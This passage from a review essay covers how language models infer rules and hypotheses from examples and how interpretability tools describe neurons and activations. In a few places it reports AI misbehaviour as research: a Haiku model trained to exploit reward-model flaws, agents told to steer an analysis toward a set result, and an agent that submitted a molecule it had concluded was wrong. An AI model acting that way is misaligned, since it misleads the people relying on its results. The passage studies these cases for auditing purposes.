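Examples often settle the label of a new review before they settle the rule. After three reviews, both surviving rules label a warm review that includes a price as positive, so a perfect reasoner would label it correctly but might still state the wrong rule. In *Beyond Prediction*, the study of 48 artificial rules, Liu and colleagues found that it typically took 7 to 21 demonstrations to settle the label of a test case and 14 to 52 to settle the rule, depending on the rule's form. This may partly explain why right outputs came before right rules in *MIRAGE*, which did not check that its examples identified the rule.

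Ambiguity is also easy to create by accident. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms coloured grids. They checked the puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2 percent that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples.

### Which parts of the rule go wrong

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by listing every rule of the relevant form and counting how many fitted the demonstrations. After 5 demonstrations, the typical number of rules that fitted besides the true one ranged from 82 to 41,537, depending on the form. After 12 it ranged from 2 to 660, and after 30 it was at most 4. After 100 demonstrations, only the true rule fitted in 47 of 48 cases, and after 200, in all 48.

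Each case in their data has seven or eight attributes, named x1, x2 and so on, and at most four of them matter. Depending on the rule, the label is HELP if all of the rule's conditions hold, if at least one holds, or if at least a set number hold. The prompt tells the model which form applies. A typical rule might require x1, x2 and x4 each to be low or medium.

The four models labelled new cases correctly 67 to 83 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The rules they stated gave the right label only 50 to 63 percent of the time. At most 6 percent of the stated rules matched the true one on all the inputs checked, and for most models and forms none did. Among the test cases a model had labelled correctly, its stated rule gave the wrong label for 32 to 39 percent. Qwen2.5-72B was right where its rule was wrong in 84 cases, and the reverse was true in only 18.

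The stated rules included 6.6 to 7.5 attributes on average, nearly all of those available, although the prompt asked for only those that matter. The models were much better at applying a rule than finding one. With the true rule in the prompt, they labelled 64 to 99 percent of cases correctly, and 81 to 100 percent when they reasoned step by step.

These errors can't have come from familiar ideas about the subject, because x1 and x2 don't refer to any subject. A wrong statement is therefore not enough to show that a model fell back on its prior. The researcher also needs to show that the wrong rule is the familiar one.

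Liu and colleagues next gave the models parts of the answer. Naming the relevant attributes raised the share of correct rules to between 19 and 84 percent when all conditions had to hold, but left it at zero for the other two forms. Adding the levels that each attribute may take raised the share to at least 81 percent for every model on the two simpler forms, but for those forms the attributes and levels are the whole rule, so the models only had to copy them.

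The more revealing test added one wrong level to each relevant attribute. The share of correct rules fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and form, and in the twelfth it was already zero. For Mistral's model, it fell from 100 to 3 percent on rules that require a set number of conditions. The added level often made the hint absurd. For example, an attribute that had to be low or medium could now take any value. In a rule where one condition is enough, every case would then be HELP, even though half of the demonstrations were labeled HURT.

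The models mostly did not correct the hint, even though they had at least 100 examples to correct it with. To some extent they were following the prompt, which presented the hint as information. But a task description that suggests a plausible wrong rule might well have the same effect.

Training closed the gap between labels and statements. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, on 3,000 rules that require a set number of conditions, then tested it on rules with new combinations of attributes.

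| Training | Correct labels | Correct rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| Stating rules only | 50% | 96% |
| Stating rules and labelling | 98% | 97% |

The results were about as good on the two forms of rule that were not in the training data. A 7-billion-parameter model can evidently extract such rules from demonstrations, so the larger models' failures are not due to missing information or too few parameters. The model in the middle row almost always states the right rule but labels at chance. Training only on rules may have damaged its ability to answer with a label, much as training GPT-3 on labels may have damaged its ability to write explanations. After joint training, the model gets both the rule and the labels right, but this doesn't show that it uses its stated rule when it labels.

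### Models from 2025 and 2026

The four large models in *Beyond Prediction* were not trained to reason at length before answering, and prompting them to reason, or to criticise and revise their rules, did not reliably help. Reasoning models may do better. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that they are significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that influence their answers, but those cues are hints in a prompt, not rules inferred from examples.

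*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 480 grid puzzles. Each model gave a rule and an output grid in a single answer. The grid matched the rule more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not the grid was correct. This is weaker evidence that a model applies its stated rule than a match between answers to separate prompts, because a model that writes both together can fit one to the other.

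When the puzzles were in text form, about 27 percent of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that the puzzle's designers had not intended, compared with about 7 percent for people. Most of o3's 27 percent were rules that fitted all the demonstrations, and only about 6 percent were wrong. In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour. Both rules fitted every demonstration, so such cases are better evidence of which rules a model favours than of a failure to learn.

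When the puzzles were shown as images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. For o3, the rates were 40.0 percent for rules and 29.2 percent for grids. Beger and colleagues attribute much of this to trouble reading the images. They also ran 48 test cases three times, and each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54 to 56 percent of cases. A mismatch between one stated rule and one set of labels may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

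A few correct answers are weak evidence that a model applies the right rule consistently. Mondorf and colleagues gave each puzzle ten test grids. The most accurate open model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 percent of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles.

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, combined identifying demonstrations with separate scores for stating and acting. In their text game, a guardian's class and role determine which weapon defeats it, and the model has to infer the rule from accounts of earlier adventurers. Since a player could simply try every weapon, success counts for more when it comes early:

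efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of attempts that trying everything would take and t is the number the model used. If n is 6, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the second 0.4 and on the sixth 0.

Across six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash, and eight tasks, models that stated the rule better also tended to act more efficiently (correlation 0.54, compared with 0.85 for the seven human players). Some models acted fairly well while scoring near zero on stating the rule. Zheng and colleagues suspect that these models copied from the demonstrations, which sometimes include the weapon that the new guardian requires. When they varied the number of demonstrations, performance on several tasks rose until there were enough to identify the rule and then levelled off, as it should if the models were inferring the rule. On one task, performance instead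 followed the success rate of guessing among weapons already seen.

*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) also reports that models that state more accurate rules give more accurate answers about images. Such correlations across models don't show that a particular answer came from the rule stated with it, because a stronger model may be better at both stating rules and answering questions.

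### Finding out why a statement is wrong

When the model's labels fit the examples but its stated hypothesis does not, the model may have defaulted to a familiar rule, searched too few alternatives, or worded a good hypothesis poorly. A few follow-up tests help distinguish these explanations.

A model that chooses from a list of rules doesn't have to find the rule itself or put it into words. In ArticulateRules, GPT-4 always chose the correct rule but wrote it correctly only 72 percent of the time, so it could recognise rules that it failed to produce. Replacing meaningful names with made-up ones tests whether prior knowledge influences the model. In the text game, this made almost no difference, so familiar associations explain little of the models' difficulty there.

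A model may also state the right rule but apply it incorrectly. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) treats following a stated rule, predicting from examples and inferring a rule as separate abilities. Researchers can test rule-following by putting the correct rule in the prompt. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-70B, asking it whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive and explaining how to scan for a counterexample. The explanation helped with short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

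A model may sometimes have no rule to state. In *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), o3-mini judged sentences in an artificial language by comparing them with the examples and rejecting any that did not match. In many runs it reported that it could not derive general rules, which accurately described how it had labeled the sentences. People can learn patterns they can't describe, and *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) raises the possibility that models can too.

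If a model's labels follow a rule it doesn't state, the researcher can look for that rule in the labels. For example, adding a price to a complaint and changing nothing else shows whether price affects the label. Repeating this with other features can reveal a pattern that the model learned from the demonstrations but left out of its explanation.

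## Explaining a model's neurons and activations from examples

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, also ask models for hypotheses based on examples. They show one model, the explainer, snippets of text and how strongly some part of another model activated on each, then ask what that part responds to. The snippets are the demonstrations, and the activation strengths are the labels. The explainer's answers are harder to judge than a rule about hotel reviews, because nobody knows in advance what a given part of a network does. There are also far too many parts to check by hand. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million of them in GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Usually only another language model checks a description, and its prior is probably much like the explainer's.

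### From snippets to a score

A neuron is a number the network computes at each token, and its value at a given token is called its activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is called a feature and has its own activation at every token. The same explanation procedure works for neurons and features, so "unit" here means either.

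Researchers run a large collection of text through the network and keep the snippets where the unit was most active. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), for example, kept up to 12 snippets per feature, with up to 18 tokens on either side of the peak, and marked the tokens that activated the feature most. The explainer then reads the snippets and writes a description.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) also introduced a way to score a neuron's description. A model that sees only the description guesses the neuron's activation at each token of a text, and the score depends on how well the guesses correlate with the real values. Two methods that take less compute are now common. In detection, a judge model reads the description and decides which whole snippets activate the unit. In fuzzing, the snippets have marked tokens, and the judge decides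 which marks are correct.

### How "legal documents" can score 93 percent

Suppose a unit fires only on a semicolon followed by "and", as in "pay the rent on time; and". Contracts and statutes use this pattern at the end of the second-to-last item in a list, so the 15 snippets that activate the unit most all come from legal texts. The explainer writes "legal documents", a familiar concept that fits every snippet.

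In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) scored descriptions by detection on 50 snippets that activate the feature and 50 random ones that do not. Suppose that for this unit, 44 of the activating snippets are legal texts and the other 6 come from old novels, while one of the random snippets is a legal text. A judge that answers yes to legal texts and no to everything else gets 44 of the activating snippets and 49 of the random ones right.

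| Test snippets | "Legal documents" | "A semicolon followed by 'and'" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 activating, 50 random | 93% | 100% |
| 50 activating, 50 legal texts without the pattern | 44% | 100% |

The first test barely separates the two descriptions because they disagree on only 7 of the 100 snippets. The other 93 fit both, like the warm hotel reviews that mentioned a price. Legal texts without the pattern separate them better. Scoring individual tokens also helps, because "legal documents" doesn't specify which token in a contract matters. With fuzzing, however, the wrongly marked tokens must also come from legal texts, or the judge can again rely on topic.

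*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that Neuronpedia, a public library of such descriptions, labelled one feature as web development instructions, but texts written to match that label did not activate it. The feature responded to a narrower subject, the programming language Dart. Another feature had the label "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. In both cases the explainer had found a category that it already knew and that fit the snippets but was too broad.

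The choice of snippets also affects how broad a description is. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) compared descriptions of 512 features. Judges recognised 71 percent of new activating snippets when the descriptions were based on snippets from a text collection, and 38 percent when they were based on artificial texts that a model had generated to activate the feature. However, the descriptions based on artificial texts were better at excluding snippets that did not activate the feature.

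### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

A description can also be accurate without revealing anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by running the whole procedure on networks with random weights. They used the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

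- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output)
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each input token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

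For each version, they trained sparse autoencoders on 100 million tokens of web text, at every layer of the smaller models and at intervals in the larger ones. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the descriptions and judged them, mainly by fuzzing. They scored the descriptions by AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5.

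The random networks scored much closer to the trained one than to the noise version, which Heap and colleagues had expected to score at chance. This held across model sizes and autoencoder settings, and a smaller set of runs with ten times as much training text gave similar results. The noise version shows that the procedure does not give high scores to everything.

Random networks score well because they still treat each word consistently. If "Stark" always enters as the same vector, some feature further on is likely to respond to it, and "fires on the word 'Stark'" is an easy description to verify. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activation over tokens,

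H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. H is 0 if all of it falls on one token and 3 if it is spread evenly over eight. In random networks, entropy tended to be low at every layer, while in trained networks it rose in later layers. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

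The descriptions of random networks also show the explainer's prior. In one randomised network, a feature fired on "Stark" in all three published snippets, which mentioned Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The explainer described the feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Training had not put this concept in the network, so it can only have come from the explainer.

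The original version of the paper, from January 2025, concluded that sparse autoencoders may offer limited insight into what a network has learned to compute. The later version, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, concludes more cautiously that a high average score is not enough to show that a feature reflects learned computation. It does not deny that features of trained networks reflect such computation. According to a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring procedure. The entropy results support their explanation, since the average score hides a difference that is visible in individual features.

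Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, features from a fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 for interpretability. Features whose directions had to stay within 37 degrees of random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8) scored 0.88, but they could still learn a good deal within that limit. In a stricter version, which set what activates each feature at random and kept it fixed, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7.

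The difference between 0.88 and 0.90 is also hard to interpret because it comes from a single run. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one autoencoder with five random seeds and found that differences below 0.016 are unreliable. His autoencoder and scoring set-up differed from those used here, so that threshold is only a rough guide.

### Contrasting examples and interventions

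Showing the explainer legal texts that leave the unit inactive solves the "legal documents" problem. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) applies this idea to image models. The explainer receives one grid of images that strongly activate a neuron and another of similar images that barely activate it, and describes what appears only in the first. For the semicolon unit, both groups would contain only legal snippets, so "legal documents" would not distinguish them.

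Researchers can also test a description by writing new text, as they did for the Dart feature. If "legal documents" were the right description, a lease without the semicolon pattern would activate the unit and a cake recipe with the pattern would not. Two short texts are enough to show that both predictions are wrong.

Neither test shows whether the network uses the unit. To find out, researchers have to change the unit's activation and see whether the network's output changes as the description implies. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL both by observing activations and by changing them. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts described.

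Interventions need a random baseline too. Korznikov and colleagues used a test that edits one fact and checks whether related facts survive, for example changing Paris's country to Japan while its language stays French. The autoencoder with nearly random directions scored 0.73, and the fully trained one scored 0.72. Completely random directions scored lower, at 0.57 to 0.62, but still far from zero. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for a description unless edits with random directions fail.

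### Describing activations without seeing them

Other methods use a model called a verbalizer, which receives no snippets. Instead, it receives the activations that another model, the target, produced for one input, and answers questions about them in words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether the answers reveal anything about the target that the input text would not.

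The experiments tested Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a prompt for an ordinary model, and LIT, which trains a model to answer questions about activations. Each of the six tasks was to name a fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For the control, the same kind of model received the input text and the question but no activations. A response counted as correct if the answer appeared in its first 20 tokens. The scores for the two methods are averages over the target model's first 15 layers.

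| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, neither method beat the text. LIT did better on some tasks (0.84 against 0.76 for athletes' sports with Llama) and worse on others (0.45 against 0.58 for the countries that foods come from).

LIT did not see the text, so it must have used the activations. It probably recovered the input from them and then answered from its own knowledge. To check that this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations, and had an ordinary Llama model answer the questions from the reconstruction. The Llama model did about as well as LIT. Answering this way resembles task recognition, in that the activations identify the subject and the verbalizer supplies the fact.

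Li and colleagues then separated what the two models knew by training the target on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizer had never read. When a person's name hinted at their country, LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time. This fell to 3 percent after the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. When both the names and the attributes were made up, both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

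They also tried the reverse, training the verbalizer on the invented people and taking activations from a target that had not been trained on them. A verbalizer that described only the activations would have had no attributes to report. LIT still gave the "right" answer 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24 to 50 percent. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had few possible values and Patchscopes gets many attempts per question. Even so, the verbalizers were evidently using what they had learned about these people in their own training.

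The verbalizer may fail on invented people partly because the target's activations contain little information about their attributes. A simple classifier trained directly on those activations identified the attributes only 18 to 38 percent of the time.

### Natural language autoencoders

The best-known new verbalizers come from Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together, both starting as copies of the target model. One describes an activation in a few hundred words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The reward is higher when the reconstruction is more accurate.

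The researchers tested whether the descriptions contain facts about the input or predict the target's behaviour, and scores improved with training. But they note that a model given the full input would probably score high on all of these tests, so high scores alone would not satisfy the text-only control.

The researchers' interventions are stronger evidence. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, converted both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. This made Opus more likely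 to give the odd number the user had asked for than adding a random vector of the same kind did.

They also had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models (the models that score answers during training), which were described in fabricated documents about an Oxford study. With the autoencoder, the agent could trace the behaviour to these flaws without access to the training data. But the model that wrote the descriptions (the verbalizer) began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had inherited its training on the same documents. It may have recalled them from that training, as the verbalizers in Li and colleagues' reverse test did. Giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku would help test this, because any mention of the Oxford study would then have to come from the verbalizer.

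Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions often include false details, although the general theme is usually right. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

A good reconstruction does little to rule out such errors. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), true descriptions scored better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but they scored better than fluent alternatives with one to four false claims only 56 to 64 percent of the time. Swapping in a false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while using the description of another activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. This is the "legal documents" problem again, because a description can score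 well by getting the subject right, and wrong details barely lower the score.

Reconstruction scores also need a chance level. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares reconstructions with mismatched activations to find the average similarity by chance, called the floor, and rescales:

adjusted score = (similarity − floor) / (1 − floor).

If a reconstruction has a similarity of 0.85 and mismatched pairs average 0.70, the adjusted score is only 0.50.

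Researchers disagree about whether more training makes false details more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant in Claude models. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased in open models and proposed a different training signal that limits the increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims through several changes, including using activations from more than one layer and position. They also found that long training can lower performance on some auditing tests.

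Newer tests, including the evaluation tasks in *Activation Oracles* (2025), avoid the text-only problem by asking for something the text does not contain. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) used models trained to hold a secret word that never appears in their output. When the verbalizer answered freely, the best guide to its reliability was how often twenty sampled answers agreed, calibrated on five known words. Without calibration, agreement could just mean that the verbalizer keeps making the same guess.

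### Controls to ask for

Before believing a description of a neuron or feature, a reader should ask for at least these results:

1. The score on new text, where the non-activating snippets share the topic of the activating ones.
2. The descriptions the explainer writes from the same snippets with the activation marks removed, and with the marks shuffled. If it still writes "legal documents", it did not need the activations.
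3. The scores the same procedure gives to a network with random weights, reported feature by feature along with how many different tokens each feature responds to.

For a description of a single activation, the equivalent of the second check is a comparison with a model that receives the input text but no activations. The verbalizer should also give different answers when it describes activations from a model that lacks the knowledge in question. A claim that the network uses the concept also requires an intervention that works better than a random change of the same size.

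## What the source of a hypothesis says about how far to trust it

These controls take time and many requests to a model, and someone who only wants a hypothesis that works may see little point in them. If a rule predicts the labels of held-out reviews, it seems not to matter whether it came from the demonstrations or from the model's prior knowledge. Chemists accept the ring structure of benzene even though August Kekulé said he first saw it in a daydream.

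Bayes' rule supports much of this objection. The probability of the held-out labels under a rule depends only on the rule and the data, not on where the rule came from. A recalled rule has an advantage over one inferred from the demonstrations, because it was not fitted to their accidental features.

For some purposes, a good test is enough to trust a hypothesis, whatever its source. Sengupta and colleagues used ExperiGen to study sign-up forms on a large consumer brand's website, and it proposed that centred forms with a soft shadow get more sign-ups. The company showed the new design to a random half of its traffic and got about 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 from the other half. A web designer might have suggested centring the form from experience, so the idea may have come from the model's prior knowledge, but that would not change the increase in sign-ups.

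### Counting the same knowledge twice

The source of a hypothesis matters more when people treat the model's proposal as evidence. Suppose a reader has seen several articles on fake hotel reviews and is 80 percent sure (odds of 4 to 1) that fake reviews use more superlatives than truthful ones. A model then looks at thirty reviews and reports the same pattern. The reader takes the report for new evidence, four times as likely to appear if the pattern is real as if it is not. The reader's odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent.

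But if the model recalled the pattern from the same articles and would have reported it whatever the thirty reviews contained, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should still be 80 percent sure. A reader who uses a ratio of 4 counts the articles twice. Repeating this mistake with two more models trained on the same articles would bring the odds to 256 to 1.

A held-out test is new evidence. If its result is four times as likely when the pattern is real, the probability that it is real should be 94 percent. Counting the model's report as well would wrongly raise this to 98 percent.

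Researchers can estimate how strongly a model's report supports a pattern by also running the model on data that contradict the pattern. In the invented example about fungi, the model proposed an autumn peak in 13 of 20 runs on the original table and in 8 of 20 runs on a table altered to show a spring peak. The model was therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to propose an autumn peak when the table showed one. For a reader who was already 80 percent confident in an autumn peak, the proposal would raise that confidence to about 87 percent.

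### What a held-out test can miss

A recalled hypothesis also carries little information about the dataset. The model would propose superlatives for hotels in Chicago or any other city. A test can confirm that the pattern holds in Chicago, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know what is unusual about the Chicago reviews.

A held-out test also can't reveal a pattern that nobody proposed, so every hypothesis on a list might pass even if the list is incomplete. Sengupta and colleagues studied a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. HypoGeniC and HypotheSAEs, a newer method described below, proposed patterns in the wording of replies, such as empathy or citing evidence. ExperiGen also used the times of replies, and found that the first reply succeeded 19.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for later ones. The other methods missed this because they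 couldn't calculate with time stamps, but a model would also miss it if its prior knowledge led it to propose only patterns in wording.

Familiar patterns may also fail in unfamiliar cases. Held-out testing rejected the autumn peak in Zhao and colleagues' altered fungi data only because the held-out records had been altered in the same way. A test on European records would not show that the pattern fails in Australia.

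Held-out data usually share the quirks of the data they came from. In speeches to the US Congress, HypotheSAEs found that "I ask unanimous consent" was a sign of a Republican speaker (p < 0.001). The majority party uses this phrase to get through routine business, and 95 percent of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. When Sengupta and colleagues looked at sessions with a Democratic majority, the relation reversed. A hypothesis drawn from data, as this one was, may therefore not hold elsewhere.

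Public datasets pose a further problem because a model may have been trained on published findings about them. Researchers have studied the Chicago hotel reviews since 2011, for example. If a model's hypothesis comes from a pattern that someone found in the full collection, no part of that collection is truly held out, and testing the hypothesis on it would partly repeat the original study.

An agent that chooses its own analysis can also steer the result. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find that higher vitamin D is associated with less depression and the other to find no relation. Both had to make defensible choices about whom to include and what to adjust for, and both succeeded. For each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, the first agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points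 lower (p = 0.0006), and the second found that they were 0.005 points higher (p = 0.855).

These results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent's 95 percent interval, −0.050 to +0.060, includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect. Still, someone who read only one report would get a very different impression from someone who read only the other. These agents had instructions to reach a particular result. An agent with a strong prior might make similar choices without them, but this experiment did not test that.

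### What prior knowledge contributes

A hypothesis from prior knowledge can still be a good one. Nobody can test every possible statement about a collection of reviews, so any search has to start with the plausible ones.

Plausibility also affects how far to trust a hypothesis that passes a test. Suppose a test detects 80 percent of true hypotheses and wrongly passes 5 percent of false ones. A researcher tests 1,000 arbitrary hypotheses, of which 10 are true. About 8 true and 50 false ones pass, so only 14 percent of those that pass are true. Another researcher uses the same test on 100 hypotheses from a well-informed model, of which 30 are true. About 24 true and 4 false ones pass, so 87 percent of those that pass are true.

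Prior knowledge also helps people and models recognise noise and artefacts. ExperiGen rejected the "unanimous consent" hypothesis because its model used knowledge of how Congress works to consider which party controlled each session. In Yang and Shi's study, Sonnet's claims were less often true when it followed the probes instead of its prior. Researchers should therefore try to find out how much of a hypothesis came from the prior, and count that knowledge only once. Reducing the prior's share is useful only when the goal is to find something unexpected.

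### Evidence ignored in 68 percent of traces

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They ignored evidence in 68 percent of traces, the written records of an agent's reasoning and actions. This does not necessarily mean that models mostly disregard their data.

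That percentage comes from a sample of the runs (626, according to the appendix). Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on, then linked them wherever the text supported a connection. Every result a tool returned counted as evidence, and it counted as ignored if no link ran from it to a later judgment, hypothesis or commitment. In one trace, an agent obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed at structures one by one without consulting the list.

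A trace counts if it leaves even one result unused, so the figure does not mean that agents ignored 68 percent of their evidence. An agent that receives 20 results and has a 95 percent chance of using each would leave at least one unused in 64 percent of its traces. This may be why the rate was highest for Claude (81 percent), which performed best and tended to make more tool calls, and lowest for gpt-oss-120b (35 percent). The rate was also higher in routine workflows (82 percent) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60 percent). Workflows produce many results, such as file lists, that may need no interpretation.

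The labelling instructions probably raised the figure as well. They told Claude to leave out a link when it was uncertain, and a missing link makes evidence look ignored. Experts agreed with 95.7 percent of the labels and links in 25 traces, but they seem to have judged only the links Claude drew, so their agreement would not reveal the ones it missed.

The figure also doesn't show where the agents' hypotheses came from. In 65 percent of traces, an agent formed a hypothesis after seeing evidence that appeared to inform it, and many of these traces must also contain ignored evidence. An agent could ignore a list of files and still derive its hypothesis from a spectrum, or it could use every result to support a molecule it had recalled. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to remove or alter the evidence, as Zhang and Li did with their gene data.

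Other findings from the study are more relevant to how firmly agents hold their hypotheses. Agents revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in only 26 percent of traces. One agent noticed that its proposed molecule should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three, concluded that the proposal was wrong, and submitted it anyway.

### New hypotheses from wrong predictions

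Some methods try to make proposals depend more on the data. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, introduced HypoGeniC, which works as follows:

1. The model reads a few labelled examples and writes an initial set of hypotheses.
2. For each further example, the algorithm picks the hypotheses with the highest scores and has the model predict the label with each one. It then updates their scores.
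3. If enough of the hypotheses give the wrong label, the example goes into a pool.
4. When the pool reaches ten examples, the model writes new hypotheses from them. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring hypotheses, old and new, and empties the pool.

The score of a hypothesis is

accuracy + α√(log t / n),

where n is the number of examples it has been tried on, t is the number of training steps so far, and α sets how much to favour hypotheses with few trials. Suppose t is 50 and α is 0.5. A hypothesis that was right on 30 of 40 examples scores 0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91. One that was right on 7 of 10 scores 0.70 + 0.31 = 1.01, so the algorithm prefers it for the next example, despite its lower accuracy.

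With GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral and Claude 2.1, the updates improved accuracy on three real tasks by an average of 6 to 8 points over the initial hypotheses. These are the best results across the settings tried, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

It is sensible to look for unfamiliar hypotheses in the examples that familiar ones get wrong. But the model can draw on its prior whenever it writes hypotheses, so it may explain the ten failures with another idea it already had. Scoring removes recalled hypotheses only if they are false. This fits the finding by Liu, Yu and He that HypoGeniC did no better with demonstrations than without them. The pool of failures also collects mislabelled and untypical cases. When Sengupta and colleagues gave ExperiGen mostly examples that its current hypotheses got wrong, it improved quickly but levelled off after 10 to 15 rounds, while random examples kept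 helping.

The scores also depend on the prior knowledge of the model that applies each hypothesis. GPT-3.5 Turbo's best hypothesis about hotel reviews was 57.3 percent accurate when GPT-3.5 Turbo applied it and 75.3 percent accurate when Claude 2.1 did. The hypothesis was the same, so the 18-point difference must come from the models that applied it, though Zhou and colleagues see such transfer between models as a sign of good hypotheses.

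Zhou and colleagues also address the concern that the models already knew about these tasks. They argue that the models labelled poorly without help, and that some of the hypotheses don't appear in earlier research. Neither point settles the matter, since models can fail to use what they know, and a hypothesis can be easy to guess even if it isn't in the literature. For example, one of their new findings is that truthful reviews mention weddings and other special occasions, which many people might have suggested without reading a review. They credit the method's success to models' ability to "hallucinate" and combine relevant concepts, from which the updates then select. If that explanation is right, the data do more to choose hypotheses than to suggest them.

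### Choosing features before naming them

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, give the language model a smaller role. Their method, HypotheSAEs, converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this embedding, instead of a layer's activations, in terms of a few features. A regression then selects the features that best predict the labels. The language model is used only after this selection, to read texts in which a selected feature is strongly or weakly active and name the difference.

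The regression uses no prior assumptions about what marks a fake review, so it can select a feature that no language model would have proposed. The language model names the feature without having to infer how it relates to the labels.

The name may still be wrong, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter for labels between 0 and 1. Let S be the difference in the average label between texts with and without a property, ignoring its sign. Then

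|S(name) − S(feature)| ≤ δ.

The numerator of δ is 1 minus the smaller of two shares: the share of texts that activate the feature among those that fit the name, and the share that fit the name among those that activate the feature. The denominator is the share of all texts that don't activate the feature or the share that don't fit the name, whichever is smaller.

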